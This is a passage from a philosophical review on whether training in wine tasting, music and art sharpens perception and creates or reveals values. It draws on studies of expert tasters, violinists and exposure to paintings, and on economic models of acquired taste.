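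All of these studies compare people who chose wine with people who did not. In 1966, Richard Walk tried to train the skill. Thirty people judged whether successive sips of white wine were the same or different, and their judgements improved by 9 percent after only 20 practice trials. More recently, Wang and colleagues gave an odour test to members of Oxford University's blind tasting team before and after five weeks of training. The 19 trained tasters improved by 0.63 points on average, while 13 controls got worse by 1.25 points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from the decline among the controls, which the training cannot explain.

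In *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine* (2020), Ilja Croijmans, Speed and colleagues followed wine students for longer, but measured mental imagery instead of discrimination. Twenty students on a professional course and 37 controls imagined scenes such as a wine tasting and rated from 1 to 5 how vividly they could imagine the wine's colour, smell and taste. They did this twice, about six months apart, and the students tasted some 600 to 800 wines in between. The students' average rating rose from 3.50 to 3.86, while the controls' went from 3.16 to 3.08. The students did not come to imagine everyday smells more vividly, so they had probably not just become more generous with high ratings. But they may have rated wine higher because they thought a wine student ought to imagine it vividly, and 12 of the 32 students who began the study did not complete the second survey.

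The evidence from music is stronger. In 2006 Christophe Micheyl and colleagues measured the smallest difference in pitch that 30 classical musicians and 30 non-musicians could hear. The non-musicians needed a difference more than six times as large. The researchers then gave eight other non-musicians 14 hours of practice, and within four to eight hours their thresholds were about as low as the musicians'. Practice can therefore greatly improve hearing, and do so quickly, even in people without musical gifts. The result also suggests that fine pitch discrimination is only a small part of what musicians spend years learning.

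Wine training does less for the senses, perhaps because wines differ in many ways at once. Spence and Wang point out that perceptual learning works best when one feature varies and everything else stays constant. Students mostly practise recognising and describing whole wines, and rarely try to detect isolated compounds at barely perceptible concentrations.

### Expertise as a richer model of wine

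*An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* (Lyons and Gottfried, 2026) describes mathematically what an expert gains from this practice. Active inference is a framework that treats perceiving and acting as parts of one process, in which a person predicts what she will sense and corrects her beliefs when the prediction fails. In this account, a taster has a generative model, a set of learned expectations about the colours, smells and tastes of each kind of wine. She uses it to infer the wine from its smell.

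In one of their examples, a taster believes she has a Chablis from a cool year, expects citrus, and smells ripe pineapple. To put invented numbers on this, say that she first gave a cool year a probability of 0.8 and a hot year 0.2, and that she expects pineapple from one cool-year bottle in ten and seven hot-year bottles in ten. The probability of a hot year is now

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64

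The framework arrives at such a result by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

Here s stands for the possible wines and o for what the taster smells. Her beliefs are p(s) before the sniff and q(s) after it. The first term measures how far her beliefs have moved, and the second measures how well the revised beliefs explain the pineapple. She should change her mind only as far as the smell justifies. A novice whose whole model of Chardonnay is "crisp and dry" may notice the pineapple just as clearly, but she has no separate expectations for hot years, so she can't infer anything about the vintage.

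Training adds concepts to the model when existing ones cannot account for an experience. Lyons and Gottfried describe a novice who notices only that a wine smells unpleasant in some vague way. Once she learns to call the smell "barnyard" and attribute it to *Brettanomyces*, she can look for it in other bottles. Experts also drop distinctions that do not help. Someone who gains nothing by separating lemon from lime may settle for "citrus".

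This account fits Parr's finding that experts remember wine odours better than novices do but are no better at detecting faint ones. It also fits a test of memory for tasting terms. Experts remembered more than novices when the words described a plausible wine, such as "crisp, mineral, lime", but not when the experimenters shuffled the words into unlikely combinations. Lyons and Gottfried acknowledge that much of their evidence is indirect and that other theories of prediction could explain it. They do not claim that tasters' brains literally carry out these calculations.

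The model separates preferences from expectations, which is important for the question of values. A taster picks her next action, such as swirling the glass or pouring the wine away, partly for the information it should bring and partly for the outcomes she prefers. Learning to recognise *Brettanomyces* changes her expectations. The novice in the example already disliked the smell, so hers is another case of revealing a value. Other drinkers come to love a little of that barnyard smell in their wine. Richer expectations alone do not explain that change, and Lyons and Gottfried leave emotional processes to later extensions of the theory.

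### What experts miss

Experts can fail at tasks we would expect them to find easy. Spence (2020), in *Wine psychology*, describes a test by Vanessa Harrar and colleagues in which four experts, six intermediate tasters and five novices tried six champagnes and an English sparkling wine from opaque black glasses and estimated what percentage of each wine came from white grapes. The true figures ranged from 0 to 100, and none of the tasters could judge them correctly. The test included only four experts, and it required more than telling the wines apart, since a taster may notice that two champagnes differ without knowing which grapes are responsible.

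The same caution applies to a larger test, in which 87 tasters tried three wines made from single grape varieties and the three possible half-and-half mixtures of them. Novices, intermediates and experts all did no better than chance at identifying the mixtures. This shows that they could not recognize blending by taste, at least in these wines, but they may have been able to tell the six samples apart.

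Robert Hodgson's 2008 study of judges at the California State Fair is harder to explain away. Hodgson had judges taste three samples from the same bottle among other wines, without telling them. Only about one judge in ten scored all three samples within a single medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. If an idealized judge's verdict is supposed to determine how good a wine is, it matters which of a judge's three verdicts we start from. Hume's appeal to a joint verdict helps, because random errors tend to cancel out when many judges score the same wine.

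A joint verdict does not correct errors that everyone makes in the same direction. In a 2001 experiment, Gil Morrot, Frédéric Brochet and Denis Dubourdieu gave wine students a white wine dyed red, and the students described its smell in terms usually used for red wine. Wang and Spence later gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the same white wine dyed to look like the rosé. Experienced tasters judged the dyed wine much more like the rosé than the white, and participants described it with words for red fruit. Colour seemed to influence the experienced tasters more than the novices.

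The smell of the wine could have corrected some of these mistakes. When Jordi Ballester and colleagues asked experts and novices to sort 18 wines by smell from dark glasses, both groups separated the reds from the whites correctly but failed with the rosés. One explanation, from Lyons and Gottfried's model, is that colour is normally a good guide to flavour and experts have learned more about what each shade predicts, so a dye gives them more specific false expectations. But the dye didn't completely fool the tasters in Wang and Spence's experiment, who liked the dyed wine less than either real wine and found it harder to describe than the real rosé.

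### Do experts taste something different?

A taster who writes "raspberry" about a white wine dyed pink may taste raspberry, or may only infer it from the color. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about expertise in general. A Cabernet may taste different to an expert, or it may taste the same to her as to anyone else and she just identifies it faster.

Kevin Connolly writes in The Brains Blog's *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* that he first favoured the second view but changed his mind because of the evidence. Writers from distant times and places, including Vedānta Deśika, report that things look or sound different after practice. Neuroscientists have also found changes in the brain areas that first process sensory signals. In one experiment, people practised detecting a faint pattern tilted at 45 degrees. Afterwards their primary visual cortex responded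 more strongly to the pattern, but only at that angle. Connolly argues that we would not expect such a change if they had only learned to make fast inferences. He accepts that the reports are anecdotal and that brain scans do not show what an experience is like, but he thinks each kind of evidence makes up for what the other lacks.

The argument is more convincing for tilted patterns than for wine. In brain scans of seven sommeliers and seven novices, the sommeliers showed more activity in areas including one associated with working memory, while the novices showed more in the primary taste area. The sommeliers' extra activity looks more like thinking than sharper sensation, but participants lay flat and received the wine through a tube, 2 millilitres at a time, so the result may not apply to ordinary tasting.

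Experiments on instruction give mixed results too. After reading a single page about the relevant shapes, students could sort photographs of day-old chicks by sex nearly as well as professional chick sexers. They seem to have used features they could already see. But people became better at telling beer samples apart by tasting more of them, and learning more words for flavours did not help.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a change in perception. Connolly and Adrienne Prettyman require a change in what the experience is like. Elijah Chudnoff holds that perceptual learning sometimes consists in acquiring new perceptual facts, such as which features matter most for sorting things into kinds. Suppose a student learns that acidity matters most for identifying Chablis, but the wine tastes the same to her as before. On Chudnoff's view, she may have learned something perceptual,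 but Connolly and Prettyman would say that her perception has not changed.

Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, define the qualities of a person's perceptions by the differences she can detect, so anyone who learns to tell more smells apart comes to have more finely divided smell qualities. They also allow perceptions to have qualities that the person is unaware of, because people who believe they are guessing often discriminate correctly. Oddly, this implies that when novices unknowingly tell two wines apart as well as experts do, their perceptions of the wines already have different qualities, and they are just unaware of the difference.

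The answer affects how much an idealized agent could gain from information alone. If experts only judge differently, a novice could catch up with them by learning facts, as the students did with the chicks. Full information would then be most of what idealization requires. The novice could also check what an expert told her against the wine as it already tastes to her. If they still disagreed about its merit, they would differ in what they care about or in some belief about the wine, such as whether its smell comes from a fault.

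If the wine tastes different to the expert, no list of facts will let the novice taste what the expert tastes, and the novice will have to practise. With practice, the novice may taste a flavour she has never experienced. If she comes to treasure that flavour for its own sake, and nothing in her earlier values favoured liking it, her training has created a value.

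## Whether finer perception changes what people like

People come to like bitter coffee, strong cheese and difficult paintings in several ways, some of which involve no improvement in perception. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025), a review of research on unfamiliar food and drink, describes five ways people come to like something new. These differ in how much they depend on perceiving more.

### Five routes to a new liking

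The simplest explanation is mere exposure. People often like a thing more just because they have met it before, an idea the psychologist Robert Zajonc made famous in 1968. With food, part of the reason may be that a strange dish stops seeming risky once it has done no harm. People don't have to notice anything new about a thing to like it more. In one set of experiments, people saw unfamiliar Chinese characters up to three times, and their liking grew about as much when each showing lasted 4 milliseconds as when it lasted a full second. In *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) found that 5-millisecond showings could also affect mood. People who had seen five images five times each felt better afterwards than people who had seen 25 images once each.

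Recent results on the mere exposure effect have been mixed, according to The Psychologist, and the effect may be weaker for faces than for songs or pictures. It also depends on attention. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Nanay cites an experiment with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Seeing it repeatedly made people like rabbits more, but only if they had seen it as a rabbit. Nanay therefore counts mere exposure as a kind of perceptual learning, though one that happens late in perceptual processing. But this learning may not make people any better at telling one rabbit from another.

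A second route is association, in which a flavour gains appeal by arriving together with something the person already likes, such as sugar, calories or the lift from caffeine. For this to work, a student who drinks sweet coffee before every lecture only has to recognise the taste of coffee, not discern anything more in it. Finer perception can still affect how far a learned like or dislike spreads to other flavours. Rats that have sampled two flavours in alternation become better at telling them apart, and if one flavour later has a bad consequence, their aversion spreads less to the other.

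Adaptation works by making people perceive less of something. Korean consumers who were new to Emmental, Gorgonzola and Parmigiano Reggiano at first described them as bitter, unbalanced and full of off-flavours, but chose such terms less often after repeated tastings. Americans with more experience of kimchi tend to prefer it spicier and more fermented. Hong suggests that as eaters become less sensitive to the burn and the fermented smell, they notice flavours that these had masked. That is plausible, but the kimchi result compares different people, and those who always enjoyed strong flavours may simply have eaten more kimchi. Habit also doesn't always dull perception. Some studies found that regular consumers of a food are less sensitive to its bitterness, but frequent drinkers of canned coffee rated it as more bitter than occasional drinkers did.

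The fourth route is a growing preference for complexity. People who try things somewhat more complex than they like best tend to come to like more complex things. Food researchers define complexity as the number and variety of attributes a person perceives and how well she can tell them apart. This route therefore depends on perceiving more, since a cheese is complex only to someone who can separate its flavours. But repeated exposure doesn't always lead to more demanding tastes. In other studies, people who at first preferred strong iced tea or saltier bread came to prefer the milder versions.

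Finally, finer discrimination might itself change what people like. Researchers served Indonesian consumers stir-fried spinach made with different kinds of doenjang, a Korean fermented soybean paste unfamiliar to them. At first, the participants liked the dishes about equally. After four exposures, they could pick out the doenjang they thought best suited the spinach. We would expect this if they had learned to taste the differences and their preferences had changed as a result. However, the dishes may have tasted different to them from the start, and the repeated meals may have taught them what doenjang is supposed to taste like rather than made them better at tasting differences.

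A study by Sophie Tempere comes closer to isolating the effect of finer discrimination. Participants practised with samples of geosmin, an earthy-smelling compound, and followed instructions to concentrate on earthy smells. Afterwards they rejected wine at lower concentrations of geosmin than before. People who received no samples or instructions showed no such change. Training seems to have extended an existing dislike to fainter traces, much as one would expect from Hume's argument about rules. But the instructions may also have suggested to participants that an earthy wine is faulty.

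The same difficulty affects most research on trained taste, as Hong acknowledges. Courses supply facts along with tastings, so a change in liking could come from either. In one comparison, people who tasted black tea and took lessons on it became better at telling high-quality from low-quality tea than people who only drank it over the same period. The lessons may have given students a belief about which teas are good, or directed their attention to floral and fruity notes that the other group never picked out.

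### What trained tasters enjoy

The largest body of evidence on training and enjoyment comes from 17 blind tastings that the food and wine critic Robin Goldstein organised in the United States in 2007 and 2008. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyses the results. The 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines, which cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

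Across all the tasters, people enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. About 12 percent of the volunteers had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, and for them the pattern differed. The researchers fitted a line for each group:

untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a rise from $5 to $10 counts the same as a rise from $50 to $100. For a $10 bottle, the equations give a rating of about 2.23 from an untrained taster and 2.10 from a trained one. For a $100 bottle, they give 2.12 and 2.30. On a 100-point scale, a wine ten times as expensive would rate about four points lower with untrained tasters and about seven points higher with trained ones.

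These effects are small. The equations account for only about half of one percent of the variation in ratings, so a wine's price is almost useless for predicting whether a given person will enjoy it. The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups is fairly strong (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters enjoy expensive wine more than cheap wine is weaker. If price made no difference to them, a slope at least as steep as theirs would arise by chance nearly one time in ten (p = 0.095).

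Below $25.70, where the lines cross, trained tasters gave lower ratings than untrained ones. About four-fifths of the ratings in the sample were for wines costing between $6 and $15. If training caused the difference, it made people enjoy most of these wines less, which would resemble Hume's example of a listener who finds ballads painful once he knows finer poetry.

The data can't establish that training made tasters enjoy expensive wine more. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the trained tasters had acquired a taste, or had some innate ability that also led them to take a course. Suppose a hundred people in a town have always enjoyed the tannic wines that happen to cost more, and only those hundred enrol in a course. A blind tasting would then show trained tasters enjoying expensive wine more, even though the course had changed nobody's taste. Suppose instead that the hundred began with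 the same tastes as everyone else and the course altered them. The tasting would give the same result, because it measures each person's preferences only once.

The researchers' statistical corrections do not rule out self-selection. In one version of the analysis, they adjusted for some tasters giving higher scores than others and found the same pattern. But that adjustment only removes differences that apply equally to all of a person's scores, and self-selection would affect how those scores change with price. To separate the effect of training from self-selection, someone would have to assign people to a course at random and have them rate the same wines blind before and after it.

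Trained tasters also influence the price of wine. Another study that Goldstein and colleagues cite found that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. If critics push up the price of the wines they enjoy, and students learn from those critics, trained tasters will tend to enjoy expensive wine whether or not it has qualities that a sharper palate would favour.

Roman Weil tested more directly whether people who can tell two wines apart prefer the one with the better reputation. He gave tasters three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and asked which was the odd one out. When the wines came from a celebrated vintage and a poor one, 41 percent of tasters chose correctly, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Those who chose correctly were about as likely to prefer the poor vintage as the good one. Weil found the same with a producer's reserve and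 regular bottlings, although in both tests one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other.

Preferences were about evenly divided among the tasters who answered correctly, but most of those tasters were probably guessing. If each taster either noticed the difference or guessed at random, about 11.5 percent noticed it, and a third of the remaining 88.5 percent, or 29.5 percent of all tasters, guessed correctly. Guessers would therefore make up over 70 percent of those who answered correctly. If they split evenly between the vintages, only about 64 percent of the tasters who answered correctly would have preferred the better vintage, even if everyone who noticed the difference did. Weil's result counts against a universal preference for the better vintage, but less strongly than it first appears to.

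### Paintings that people see repeatedly

Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, asked whether people admire famous pictures partly because they see them often. Cutting matched 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures by artist, style and subject, and counted how often each picture appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. Across the pairs, 166 students preferred the more frequently published picture 59 percent of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3 percent of the pictures.

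Students may have preferred the more published pictures because publishers reproduce better pictures and students can recognise them. Cutting thought otherwise, and showed 24 of the pairs to 63 children aged six to nine, who had seen far less Impressionist art. The children chose the more published picture 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, and seemed mainly to like bright colours. This result fits both the exposure explanation and the view that people need some experience before they can recognise quality.

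Cutting's last experiment is harder to explain by the quality of the pictures. In 21 meetings of a psychology course, he showed students pictures from 51 of the pairs for about two seconds each, without comment. The less published picture in each pair appeared four times and the more published one once. Afterward, 116 students chose between them, and the more published pictures won only 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same pairs among the earlier students. About eight seconds of viewing each less published picture, spread over weeks, was apparently enough to shift the students' preferences. Such brief viewing is unlikely to have taught them to see much more in the pictures.

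Still, differences in publication accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in preference between pairs in the first experiment. All the pictures were also by accomplished painters, so exposure might only affect preferences between works of similar merit.

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested how repeated exposure affects people's liking for bad art. They compared paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics have ridiculed, with little-known landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw paintings by both artists, some more often than others, over seven weeks of classes, then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking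 for the Millais paintings did not change significantly.

Accounts of the Millais result differ. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* reports that over 100 students took part, including a control group, and that exposure made them like Millais more. In their own summary, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) claim only that liking for his paintings did not decline as it did for Kinkade's. The fall in liking for Kinkade is the firmer finding.

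Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on the value of what people see. Meskin compares Kinkade's paintings to a badly made beer, which may seem fine at the first sip, though the drinker notices how unbalanced it is after a few drinks. On this explanation, repeated viewing let the students see garish colours and tired imagery that they had missed, so they liked the paintings less. Their new dislike would depend on perceiving more, unlike the likings in Cutting's experiment.

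But the experiment measured liking and did not test whether students noticed more. They may have tired of the Kinkades without seeing anything new in them. Earlier studies found that abstract paintings people disliked at first sight became less attractive with repetition, though Meskin and colleagues deny that the Kinkades were disliked in this way. The two painters also differ in many ways besides merit. For example, the Millais and the Kinkade that Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* picks out from the experiment date from 1892 and 2002.

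For a follow-up experiment, the researchers considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, which seemed like good examples of bad art. But they came to like the paintings and dropped them, reasoning that people should like bad art less as they see more of it. If a painting stops counting as bad once people come to like it, no experiment could show that exposure makes people like bad art.

How people look at a picture may matter as much as how often they see it. In another experiment, people who repeatedly evaluated a set of portraits came to prefer the more challenging ones, while people who only saw the portraits repeatedly did not. This suggests that people come to like some things only by actively engaging with them, as they would in a course on art or wine but not when shown a slide for two seconds.

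Nanay points out that Cutting's and Meskin's experiments tested only whether people liked pictures they had already seen. Trained taste also extends to new works, so someone who has learned to love Cézanne expects to enjoy a Cézanne she has never seen. Nanay suggests that exposure to a style or kind of composition may lead people to like new works that share it. Many influential film critics who trained on Antonioni and Bergman in the 1960s now admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, whose films have similar compositions. If exposure explains this, critics could agree about new films without any of the films being objectively better. The suggestion is reasonable, but Nanay offers no experiment on paintings or films that tests it.

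### Reputation in violins and wine

Concert violinists train for years to hear fine differences in sound, and many of them prize old Italian violins above new ones. In a study published in 2012, Claudia Fritz and colleagues tested whether that preference survives when players don't know which violin they are playing. Twenty-one experienced violinists wore dark goggles and tried three new violins and three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. When asked which they would most like to take home, 13 chose a new violin. One of the Stradivaris was the least popular of the six. The researchers asked 17 of the players whether their favourite was old or new, and only three answered correctly.

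Some violinists objected that a short trial in a hotel room was no test of a great instrument. Fritz and colleagues then gave ten well-known soloists two 75-minute sessions, one in a concert hall, to try six old and six new violins. When asked which violin they would take on tour in place of their own, six of the ten chose a new one. The soloists did no better than chance at guessing which violins were old.

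These players could tell violins apart and had definite preferences, but they did not prefer the old instruments as a class. The tests used few violins, and finer Stradivaris may exist. Fritz and colleagues also did not have the same players choose with the labels visible, so they did not measure the effect of reputation directly. But if players can't pick out the old violins by sound and feel, something else must explain much of the special regard for them, and reputation is the obvious candidate. A violinist may also value an old instrument for its history, which is a good reason but has nothing to do with a trained ear.

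Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008) varied reputation directly by changing the prices people were told. They gave people sips of wine in a brain scanner and told them what each wine cost. Some wines were presented at two different prices, in one case $10 and $90. As Goldstein and colleagues report, people found wine more pleasant when they thought it was more expensive, and the scans matched what they said. The price seems to have changed their enjoyment as well as their opinion. In a related experiment, people who learned that a beer contained vinegar before they drank it rated it lower than those who learned afterwards, which suggests that information affects people's ratings mainly by shaping the experience as it happens.

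Wine students usually taste famous wines with the labels showing, often with a teacher who admires them. After some years, they might enjoy a flavour they first liked for its prestige even in an unmarked glass, just as a student who first drank coffee for the sugar may come to like it without any. So although a blind tasting hides the label on the day, it can't exclude the influence of the labels the taster has seen before.

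### When greater sensitivity brings dislike

Some people perceive more without any training. Supertasters have more taste buds than most people and taste bitterness in some foods where others do not. This often makes them dislike things that other people enjoy, such as black coffee or some green vegetables, which suggests that perceiving more is not enough to make someone a better judge of food.

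A defender of Hume could answer that a supertaster needs an education suited to her palate. She might learn to separate her critical judgement from her personal taste, and to recognise an excellent espresso that she would never order. This seems possible, since a restaurant critic who hates oysters can learn which ones are fresh and well served. But such a critic's verdict would no longer express what she likes, so a theory that defines good food by what a well-placed judge enjoys could not use her enjoyment as its measure.

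Supertasters also help show whether finer perception alone changes what people like. Wine students cannot settle this, because their training also exposes them to lessons, teachers and famous labels. Supertasters are sensitive because of their bodies, without those influences, and this sensitivity alone leads to dislike at least some of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because strong bitterness is different from a trace of leather or citrus that a taster has just learned to pick out. Still, perceiving more does not guarantee that a person will like what she perceives.

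### What a trained preference is evidence of

Suppose a cellist, after ten years of lessons, prefers gut strings to steel. If she chooses gut when she can't see the strings, she perceives some difference and isn't basing that choice on reputation alone. If she also prefers gut on cellos she has never heard before, she doesn't just like the familiar sound of her own instrument. Together, these findings would make it reasonable to say that she values something in the sound.

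Neither finding shows that hearing the difference caused her to value it. Her teacher may have praised gut strings for years, or she may have grown used to a roughness that once bothered her. She may have liked darker sounds since childhood, and through training she learned which strings produce them. Or she may have been one of the few beginners who already preferred gut, and kept taking lessons for that reason.

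A cellist's explanation of why she prefers certain strings won't settle whether finer perception changed what she likes. Melchionne's *A New Problem for Aesthetics* describes experiments in which people chose between jams or art posters, and some had to give reasons. Those who explained their choice of jam changed their preferences more often and moved further from expert opinion. Those who explained their choice of poster were less likely to hang it at home later. Melchionne infers that people often adjust what they say they like to fit an attractive reason. Music and wine courses teach students to give such reasons fluently, so the strings the cellist uses when she plays alone are better evidence than her explanation.

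The link between perceiving and liking is clearest when a person already likes or dislikes the quality she learns to detect. Someone who dislikes earthy wine and learns to detect fainter traces of earth will probably dislike more wines. If she had no attitude towards a flavour or sound, the experiments don't show whether she will come to like or dislike it. Finer perception lets people value a distinction for itself, but some students may love what they have learned to notice, while others may hate it or not care.

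In a better experiment, researchers would record people's likings, then randomly assign some of them to learn to tell two unfamiliar sounds or flavours apart, without hinting that either was superior. Later, they would observe what those people chose for themselves. If most of them came to prefer the same one, and their earlier likings didn't explain it, that would be good evidence that perceiving the difference had given them a new preference. Until someone runs such an experiment, a trained person's love of a fine distinction shows that a human being can come to value it, but not that anyone else who learned to perceive it would.

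## Acquired taste as a chosen change of values

Most people acquire tastes without planning to, but some set out to do it. A man who finds opera dull might buy a season ticket and go every month, and a tea drinker might order black coffee each morning and make herself finish it. *Acquired Taste* (Arielli, 2018) distinguishes two senses in which they might acquire these tastes. In the weak sense, people discover that they like something, or learn enough to appreciate it. In the strong sense, they mould their preferences until they like something they used to dislike.

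In the eighteenth century, Edmund Burke thought that people who had come to like tobacco or garlic could still tell this acquired taste from a natural one, and he treated the natural taste as the true standard. Montesquieu thought that natural and acquired tastes alter each other. If he was right, someone who has learned to like coffee no longer has an unaltered natural taste to check the new one against.

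When someone sets out to acquire a taste, the reason behind the wish is a better guide than the wish itself to how far their earlier attitudes support the new taste. Suppose a man wants to like opera because his employer does. He would have wanted to like golf under a different employer, and nothing he cares about favours what opera itself offers. If he wants to like opera because big voices have always thrilled him, his earlier attitudes support the new taste much more. Judging by the wish alone would make the new taste seem fully supported in both cases, because a wish to like opera favours opera over everything else. It might then seem that nobody could create a value on purpose.

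### Pretending to like something

In a 2007 essay, the philosopher Kevin Melchionne described acquired taste as a belief someone intentionally adopts, or an adaptive preference. In *Notes on Acquired Taste*, Leslie gives the example of a drinker who disliked his first whisky but kept trying, perhaps because his father drank it or because it had prestige, until he no longer had to.

The social theorist Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He has learned nothing about the grapes, but his new opinion spares him some frustration. The fox changes only a belief, but a preference can adapt in the same way, as when a man who cannot afford to travel stops wanting to. Elster thought that such changes happen without the person noticing, and contrasted them with deliberate attempts to shape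 one's own character.

Someone who sets out to like opera knows what she is doing, at least at first, so she seems unlike the fox. But her methods may work better if she forgets about them. *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (Arielli, 2016) lists methods such as acting as if one already had the taste, spending time with people who have it, attending only to the good points, and finding persuasive words for them. A newcomer who does all this will tell people she loves an opera before she does. She may come to believe it while it is still false, and her mistake may be hard to correct because people often find it difficult to grasp their own aesthetic experience, as Melchionne argues elsewhere.

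Such a newcomer does not yet value opera. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in dividing valuing into four parts: believing that a thing is good, being emotionally sensitive to it, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. The newcomer has the belief and may act on it, but she lacks the feeling, so her training has neither created nor revealed a value.

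Sometimes people come to like what they only pretended to like. Arielli describes an ambitious employee who develops a passion for tennis after noticing that his boss plays. Suppose he comes to love the game and keeps playing for years after the boss retires. His ambition would have led him to sailing just as readily if his boss had sailed, so unless he already enjoyed something that tennis offers, such as close competition, his training created this value. If he instead quits as soon as the boss retires, his liking was probably an adaptation to circumstances. We could test the fox the same way, by lowering the branch and seeing whether he eats the grapes.

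Some people would call the employee's taste inauthentic even if it lasts. Arielli replies that they are assuming a true self whose tastes are free of outside influence. Nobody has such a self, because upbringing, biology and culture shape all our tastes, including the ones that feel most natural. He proposes asking instead whether a person has reflected on the influences that shape her taste and tried to manage them. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone prefers bridge to poetry but thinks it would be better to prefer poetry. That person can exercise autonomy by taking up poetry.

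This is a good reply to the idea of a pure inner self. But reflection does not separate the cases that worry people, since the employee may have reflected carefully on how to please his boss. Arielli's later distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motives separates them better. A person with an intrinsic motive sincerely wants to appreciate something unfamiliar, while a person with an extrinsic motive wants the taste as a means to status or company. Critics say that extrinsic tastes are unstable because people readjust them when their circumstances change. Arielli thinks that a person who comes to take real pleasure in something may be having a legitimate aesthetic experience, even if the taste is unstable. That seems right about liking, but valuing requires more. An employee who enjoys tennis but feels faintly ashamed of how he came to it lacks the fourth part of valuing in Scheffler's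 account.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, deny that the opera-goer's taste changes, and propose that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. They were answering an earlier economist, Alfred Marshall, who had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker agree that he will want more music, but they explain this without a change of taste.

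On their account, people do not ultimately want tickets or recordings. They want something that they produce for themselves with the help of these, which in this case is music appreciation:

M = f(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening, and S is the listener's skill, which grows with earlier listening and with education. More time or skill yields more appreciation, and a more skilled listener gains more from an extra hour. The listener's satisfaction is a fixed function of M and Z, where Z is everything else he enjoys.

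An invented case shows how listening can rise under a fixed preference. A man has ten free hours a week. He spends t of them on opera and the rest on other pastimes, so Z = 10 − t. Let M = t × S, and let his satisfaction be

U = √M + √Z

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. His skill is 0.25 as a beginner and 1 after some years.

| Weekly hours of opera | Satisfaction at skill 0.25 | Satisfaction at skill 1 |
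|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 |

The beginner does best with two hours a week and the skilled listener with five. (In general, the best choice is 10S/(1 + S) hours.) The formula for U is the same in both columns, even though his friends will say that he has fallen in love with opera. The only change is that one unit of appreciation now takes him one hour instead of four.

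Listening can fall as skill grows. If the man's satisfaction were −1/M − 1/Z instead, he would start at about six hours and 40 minutes a week and cut back to five, because his greater skill would give him plenty of appreciation in less time. Stigler and Becker note more generally that time spent on music is more likely to rise the more elastic the demand for appreciation is, meaning the more strongly people respond when appreciation takes less time to get.

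The example also leaves out future enjoyment, which matters when someone chooses to acquire a taste. An hour at the opera adds to the skill a person will have next year, so Stigler and Becker treat part of a beginner's listening as an investment. This gives the man a reason to sit through performances he barely enjoys. Young people have more reason to start because they have more years to enjoy the return.

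On this account training creates no new value, and its effect comes closest to revealing an existing one. The man always wanted music appreciation, and he has become better at getting it. But the model assumes that the beginner in the table wants appreciation exactly as much as the skilled listener does. If the beginner had never thought about music, it would be odd to say that he cared about it. His fixed preference would then resemble the readiness to love fugues in a man who has never heard one, which may not be an attitude at all.

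### Evidence for a new value

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and defend it by its usefulness. Findings about music lessons are consistent with both their thesis and the opposing view. CultureCase (2025) summarises research by Loretta Ho, Blair Wheaton and Shyon Baumann at the University of Toronto, who found that lessons at any time of life make a taste for classical music and opera more likely, and that longer exposure makes it more likely still. Lessons could have this effect by building skill, creating a love of music, or both. People who are already inclined to like such music may also stay in lessons longer.

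Changing how much time appreciation takes offers a sharper test. If a listener's hours rose because appreciation came to take less time, they should fall a good deal when it takes more. Suppose the local opera house closes, and the drive to another means that the skilled man in the table must give up two free hours for every hour of music. Under the same preference, his best choice falls from five hours of opera to one hour and 40 minutes. If he gives up nearly all his other pastimes to keep attending for five hours, that preference cannot explain both the original rise and his continued attendance. A different fixed preference might, but the economist would have to say what it is and use it to predict something else.

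A second test is whether a person cares about something even when doing so brings them no appreciation of it. A woman who has gone deaf after thirty years of attending opera might still give money to keep the opera house open. She can no longer hear the music, so a preference for appreciating music does not explain her gift, and she seems to value opera itself.

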